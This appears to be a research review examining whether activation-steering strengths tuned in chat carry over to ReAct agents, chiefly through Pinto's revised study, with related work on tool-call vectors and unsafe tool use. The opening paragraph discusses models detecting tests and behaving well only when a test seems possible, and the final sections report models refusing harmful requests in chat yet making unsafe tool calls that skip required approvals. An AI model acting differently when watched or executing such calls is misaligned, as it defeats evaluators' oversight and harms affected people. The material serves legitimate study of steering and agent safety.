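The method may become less reliable as models become more capable. A weaker model may rely on a few obvious signs of a test, such as a fictional company with a convenient scandal, and a single direction may capture most of its suspicion. A stronger model can infer from many details that it is being tested, and can infer it again at a later step after steering has suppressed the inference once. It may also treat oddities in its own earlier answers as evidence of an experiment. If a model behaves well whenever there is even a small chance of a test, steering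 has to remove all of its suspicion to change its behaviour, which may take a push strong enough to damage its other abilities.

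## Does a strength chosen in chat carry over to an agent?

A steering strength that works in chat can be too strong or too weak for the same model in an agent scaffold, and nobody can yet reliably predict which. The most direct evidence comes from a study that Pinto, an independent researcher, first released in July 2026. Pinto later rejected the study's original measure and replaced the first version with a revision. In the revised results, Qwen2.5-7B needed about 37% less strength as an agent than in chat to reach half of the full effect. Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more, and Qwen2.5-3B needed about the same.

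### The same requests in two formats

Pinto gave each model up to 200 requests in two formats. In plain chat, the model answered directly. In the ReAct version, the identical request came with format rules and descriptions of tools the model could call before answering. The tools were dummies that returned fixed replies. The ReAct prompt was three to five times as long as the chat prompt.

The steering vector was a mean-difference direction for refusal, built from chat prompts. Pinto added it at every token, at the same layer in both formats, and measured how often the model refused. At each strength, Pinto also tried at least five random vectors of the same length. The model re-encoded the whole transcript at every turn instead of reusing its KV cache, so the vector was added to every token in the same way.

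One unintended difference between the two prompts is that only the chat version has a system instruction encouraging the model to comply. Without that instruction, the agent could refuse more readily, which would fit the results for Qwen2.5-7B but not those for Llama. Removing the instruction had no clear effect in an earlier test, but that test covered only one model at one strength.

### The vector arrives, but its effect changes

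An agent's long prompt doesn't seem to dilute the push from steering before it reaches the end of the network. When Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B at a strength of 25, the activation's alignment with the vector at the steered layer rose by 0.233 in chat and 0.244 in the agent. By the last layer, the increases had shrunk to 0.086 and 0.092. Across three model families, the push that arrived was 0.83 to 1.16 times as large in the agent as in chat. In the agent, it dipped slightly after each tool result but recovered during the model's next piece of reasoning.

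The effect on behaviour varied much more. Pinto summarised it with the ratio

$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{agent}}}{\Delta_{\text{chat}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in behaviour that steering causes, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. A ratio of 2 means that steering does twice as much in the agent. Across six model families, $T$ ranged from 0.43 to 2.00. Those six ratios, and the test of prompt ingredients described below, come from interventions that make a model refuse less. For a sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5-7B, $T$ was 0.78, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.06, so there may have been no difference at all.

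The ratio was positive in all six families. Steering was weaker in some agents than in chat, but it never had the opposite effect. Pinto originally concluded that the ratio had "no universal sign", which the revision corrects.

To find out which part of the agent prompt mattered, Pinto started from the chat prompt for Qwen2.5-7B and added one element at a time. The whole agent prompt raised the ratio by 0.36, and ReAct's format rules alone raised it by 0.375. The agent's role description, the tool descriptions and the live loop of calls and results made no clear difference. This is unsurprising for the loop, since the dummy tools return nothing that the agent needs to think about, and real search results could matter more.

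In a separate experiment on sycophancy, Pinto varied what the tool returned. Results that pointed the same way as the steering strengthened its effect, while opposite results had no clear effect. The difference between the two wasn't statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the content of tool results matters.

### The ratio depends on the strength

The revision rejects $T$ as a summary because its value changes with the steering strength. Suppose that the effect of steering follows an S-shaped curve,

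$$E(a) = \frac{1}{1 + (m/a)^4}$$

where $a$ is the strength and $m$ is the midpoint strength, at which steering produces half of its full effect. The exponent 4 is an assumption that sets how steep the curve is. The table uses Pinto's measured midpoints for Qwen2.5-7B, 33.01 in chat and 20.64 in the agent.

| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 5% | 6.3 |
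| 20 | 12% | 47% | 3.9 |
| 30 | 41% | 82% | 2.0 |
| 40 | 68% | 93% | 1.4 |
| 60 | 92% | 99% | 1.1 |

The model is the same in every row, but a researcher who tested it only at strength 20 would report that the agent format nearly quadruples the effect of steering, while one who tested it only at 60 would report almost no difference.

The measured ratios moved even further. Over the range of strengths, $T$ fell from 10.05 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B. In all five pairs of curves that Pinto checked, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so whether a model is called an "amplifier" or an "attenuator" depends mostly on the strength tested. In the assumed curve the ratio never drops below 1, so a shifted midpoint doesn't fully explain what happens at high strengths.

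Models with opposite shifts can also produce nearly the same ratio. Llama needs a higher steering strength as an agent than in chat, while Qwen2.5-7B needs a lower one. Yet Llama's ratio was 1.00 at a strength of 9, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.04 at a strength of 53. Someone who saw only those two ratios would wrongly conclude that both vectors carry over to the agent unchanged.

The outcome measured matters as much as the strength chosen. When Gong and colleagues moved their tool-call vector from coding prompts to agent runs, the ratio for adding the vector was 2.6 for the score of the marker that opens a tool call, but only 0.7 for the model's decisions. For subtracting it, the ratios were about 0.74 and 0.37, respectively.

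### How far the midpoint moves

In the revision, Pinto steered each model at a wide range of strengths in both formats, fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results, and compared the midpoints. These are the results for steering towards refusal:

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in the agent | Shift (95% confidence interval) | Agent as a share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) | 121% |
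| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) | 99% |

The last column can be compared across models, even though Gemma's strengths are on a different scale. They run up to 4,096, while those of the other models stop at 77 or lower. Gemma's shift is therefore much larger in absolute terms, but as a proportion of the chat midpoint it is almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B's.

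Suppose a developer tunes each vector in chat until it has half of its full effect, then uses the same strength in an agent. Under the curve assumed above, shifts of this size would raise the effect to 87% of the maximum in Qwen2.5-7B, much stronger than the developer intended, and lower it to 32% in Llama, leaving the vector largely ineffective.

Pinto excluded OLMo-2-7B because its apparent upward shift in midpoint, the largest of any model, from 16.7 to 37.1, was a fitting error. The agent's refusal rate rose to nearly 100% at a strength of 30, then dropped to about zero at 43, where only two of 200 answers were still coherent. The fitting procedure matched the fall instead of the rise, which put the midpoint beyond the strength at which the text broke down. Anyone who fits such curves automatically could make this mistake. For the models Pinto kept, nine of the ten measured midpoints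 were clearly below the strength at which coherence falls by half.

In all five pairs of curves that Pinto compared this way, moving the chat curve sideways fits the agent's results better than stretching it vertically. When Pinto left out the highest strengths, this held in four of the five. The curves' upper limits also agreed closely. In three of the five pairs, however, the gap between the curves at a quarter of the full effect differed from the gap at three quarters, so the curves differ in shape as well as position. The midpoint shift is a convenient summary of where the curves lie, but it leaves out these differences in shape.

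### What could move the midpoint?

The most obvious possible explanation for the shift is a difference in activation size between chat and the agent. A fixed push is smaller relative to larger activations, so the midpoint should rise in proportion to their size. To explain the shift in Qwen2.5-7B, activations would have to be about 37% smaller in the agent.

Another possibility is that the agent prompt already moves the activation part of the way towards refusal. Let $c_0$ be the cosine similarity between the unsteered activation $h$ and the steering vector, and let $g = \alpha / \lVert h \rVert$ be the relative size of the push. After steering, the cosine similarity is

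$$\frac{c_0 + g}{\sqrt{1 + 2 c_0 g + g^2}}$$

Suppose the model refuses once the cosine similarity between its activation and the steering direction reaches 0.5, and let $c_0$ be that similarity before steering. If $c_0$ is 0, the push has to be 0.58 times the length of the activation. If $c_0$ is 0.2, a push of 0.37 times the length is enough, which is 37% less. A modest difference in starting alignment could therefore produce a shift as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

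A third possible explanation is that one unit of strength delivers a larger push to the later layers in one format than in the other. The first version's figures make this explanation unlikely for Qwen2.5-7B. Even if the agent received 1.16 times as much push as chat, the highest ratio across the three families, its midpoint of 20.6 would be equivalent to 23.9 in chat, well below the chat midpoint of 33.0.

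Pinto measured all three quantities and found that they didn't account for the size of the shifts or the pattern of upward and downward shifts across models. Some of the predictions for Llama had the wrong sign. But these checks were narrower than the behavioural experiment. Pinto measured starting alignment mainly at the last token of the prompt, although the vector was added at every token. The test of the delivered push covered only three pairs of curves from two models, at one strength each.

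Steering also affects more tokens in the agent, since its prompt is longer and it writes more. When Pinto matched the steered parts of the run across formats, the shift kept its direction and most of its size, so the extra steered tokens seem to account for less than half of it.

In Pinto's design, the model re-encoded the transcript at every turn, which rules out errors in how software handles the cache. But Pinto acknowledges that re-encoding with the vector switched on rebuilds the same cache, so the design doesn't rule out the build-up that can occur in long conversations. Pinto is therefore only partly right to treat cache reuse as ruled out by design. Pinto also ran a direct comparison, with 7,400 runs per condition, but didn't score it because the pre-registered rules required identical sets of requests and one condition had 199 while the other had 200.

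### Does the format change the starting point?

Another possible explanation comes from Bigelow and colleagues' log-odds formula, in which steering adds $a\alpha$ to starting log-odds of $b$, so the midpoint is $-b/a$. If an agent format makes refusal slightly more likely before any steering, it would raise $b$ and lower the midpoint without changing the curve's upper limit.

Pinto tested the formula in the first version and concluded that it fails. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of 159 requests in either format, so Pinto assumed the same starting log-odds for both. On that assumption, a strength of 24 should have raised refusals by about 25 percentage points in the agent, as it did in chat, but it raised them by 92.5 points.

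But we can't estimate the log-odds well from zero refusals out of 159. The true rates could be 0.014% in chat and 0.5% in the agent, and a sample of this size would likely contain few refusals, if any, at either rate. Under the formula, that difference alone would raise a refusal rate from 25% to about 92%. So an undetected difference in the starting rates could explain much of the gap at this strength.

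A difference in starting log-odds probably can't explain everything. If the slope $a$ is the same in both formats, the formula implies that the two curves differ only by a sideways shift, but the revised results contradict this in three of five pairs. A better test would estimate the starting log-odds directly from the probabilities the model gives to the first words of a refusal, which can be measured even when the model never refuses.

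### Building the vector in the agent format

A vector built from chat prompts might fit agents poorly. Pinto tested this with directions extracted from the same instructions in the ReAct format. The test limits how much of the shift the vector's origin can explain in one model, but it doesn't show that the origin is unimportant in general. The test also wasn't blind, because Pinto had already seen preliminary estimates from the same data.

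Directions built from agent prompts can carry over well to other agent prompts. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that raising the strength of a direction extracted from prompts offering several tools took the tool-call rate from near zero to near one in five models. The models mostly still chose suitable tools. At a fixed strength of −2, the direction also made calls to six tools absent from those prompts substantially less likely. This is encouraging for a developer who plans to add tools later, although the test with new tools measured probabilities, not completed tasks.

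Requests may also be worded differently from those used to choose the strength. Gong and colleagues tested their tool-call vector on requests that imply a need for a tool but don't tell the model to act, such as a question about whether something is true. Subtracting the vector at its original strength prevented 93% of the calls the model would otherwise have made. A modest increase, to 1.5 times that strength, was enough for the same vector to prevent all of them, while a random vector of the same length prevented 16%.

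### A forecast that failed

Pinto tried to predict the shift without running an agent at many strengths, by measuring how steering changes the model's next-word probabilities before it writes anything. For each of four models, Pinto fitted the forecast to the other three and used it to predict that model's shift. The average error was 0.28 units of strength, compared with 9.39 for guessing the average shift of the other models.

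The result depended on one choice about how to define the measurement. With every alternative that Pinto considered defensible, the forecast did worse than guessing the average. The forecast also predicted the direction of all four shifts correctly, but all four were downward, so always guessing "down" would have done equally well. An existing measure of how fragile a model is under small disturbances had an average error of 2.96, and four models were too few to establish whether that measure or the forecast was better.

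Pinto then recorded a prediction for Gemma-3-12B before running the experiment, and the prediction failed both of its pre-specified tests. Billa's logit-lens measure, which predicts fairly well where some vectors work within a single format, also predicted poorly here, with an average error of 68.8, about seven times that of guessing. This isn't evidence against Billa's original result, which concerned whether a vector works in a given format, not how far its curve moves in another.

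For now, a developer has to measure the curve in the agent itself. The developer should also use the agent to check the limits on prompt dependence and text quality that Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend for choosing a strength.

### How far to trust the shifts

The evidence that midpoints can fall in an agent is stronger than the evidence that they can rise. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B both have large downward shifts with narrow confidence intervals. Only Llama has a reliable upward shift, and the strengths Pinto tested were too widely spaced to establish its size. Under a stricter rule that leaves out the highest strengths, Llama's shift is still upward, but its confidence interval includes zero. The first version gives the upward shift some support, because a strength that raised refusals by 22 percentage points in chat had little effect on Llama as an agent.

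The direction of each shift doesn't depend much on how the data are analysed. Pinto repeated the analysis in 56 ways, varying the curve, the range of strengths and the measure of refusal. For every model included in the main results, the direction agreed in at least 93% of these analyses, but the size of the shift varied by up to a factor of three with the choice of curve.

All of these models are fairly old and small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the revised experiments measure only refusal. The episodes were also short. At the agent's midpoint, Pinto could confirm that at least 73% of Llama's episodes reached five turns, but could confirm this for only 4% of another model's episodes. Real agents may make dozens of tool calls and have to act on the results. We therefore learn from these experiments how an agent's prompt format affects steering, but much less about what happens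 deep into a task.

Pinto designed, ran and analysed the study alone, and has been unusually open about its failures, listing eight corrections to the first version. Independent replication would still be more useful than further analysis of the same runs.

Pinto also never tested directly whether the ReAct format causes the shift. Pinto planned to edit the format while keeping the task information the same and see whether the midpoint moved, but cancelled the experiment when a preliminary check couldn't rank the possible edits. The earlier test that added ingredients one at a time points to the format rules, but it measured a ratio rejected in the revision.

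### When no strength works well

Recalibration assumes that some strength gives the desired behaviour in the agent without too much damage, but such a strength may not exist for refusal. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse to carry it out with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and used fixed rules to detect unsafe tool calls, such as those that skip a required approval.

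Across the five models, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when tools were available. The researchers built a mean-difference direction from harmful and harmless chat prompts. In four of the five models, activation along this direction was lower in the tool setting than in chat. In all five, lower activation predicted unsafe calls. When an unsafe run was compared with a safe one, the unsafe run had the lower activation in 76% to 86% of cases.

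Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by raising the activation back to its value in chat, separately for each request. This prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but less than half in most models. When it worked, the model usually made no tool call rather than a safer one. Stronger steering almost eliminated unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the text.

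The choice of vector may partly explain the result. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart, which measures how well the layer distinguishes the prompts, not how well steering there controls the model. Even in chat, adding the direction at its natural size had no effect on refusals of harmless requests in two of the models. A vector selected for its effect on tool calls might have worked better. Unlike the chat prompts, the tool prompts also mentioned particular tools, so some of the drop in activation may come from that wording rather than from the presence of tools.

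With a safety reminder in the system prompt, all five models made unsafe calls on fewer of the requests they had refused in chat. The share fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B and from 37% to 11% in Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B and from 25% to 23% in Mistral-7B.
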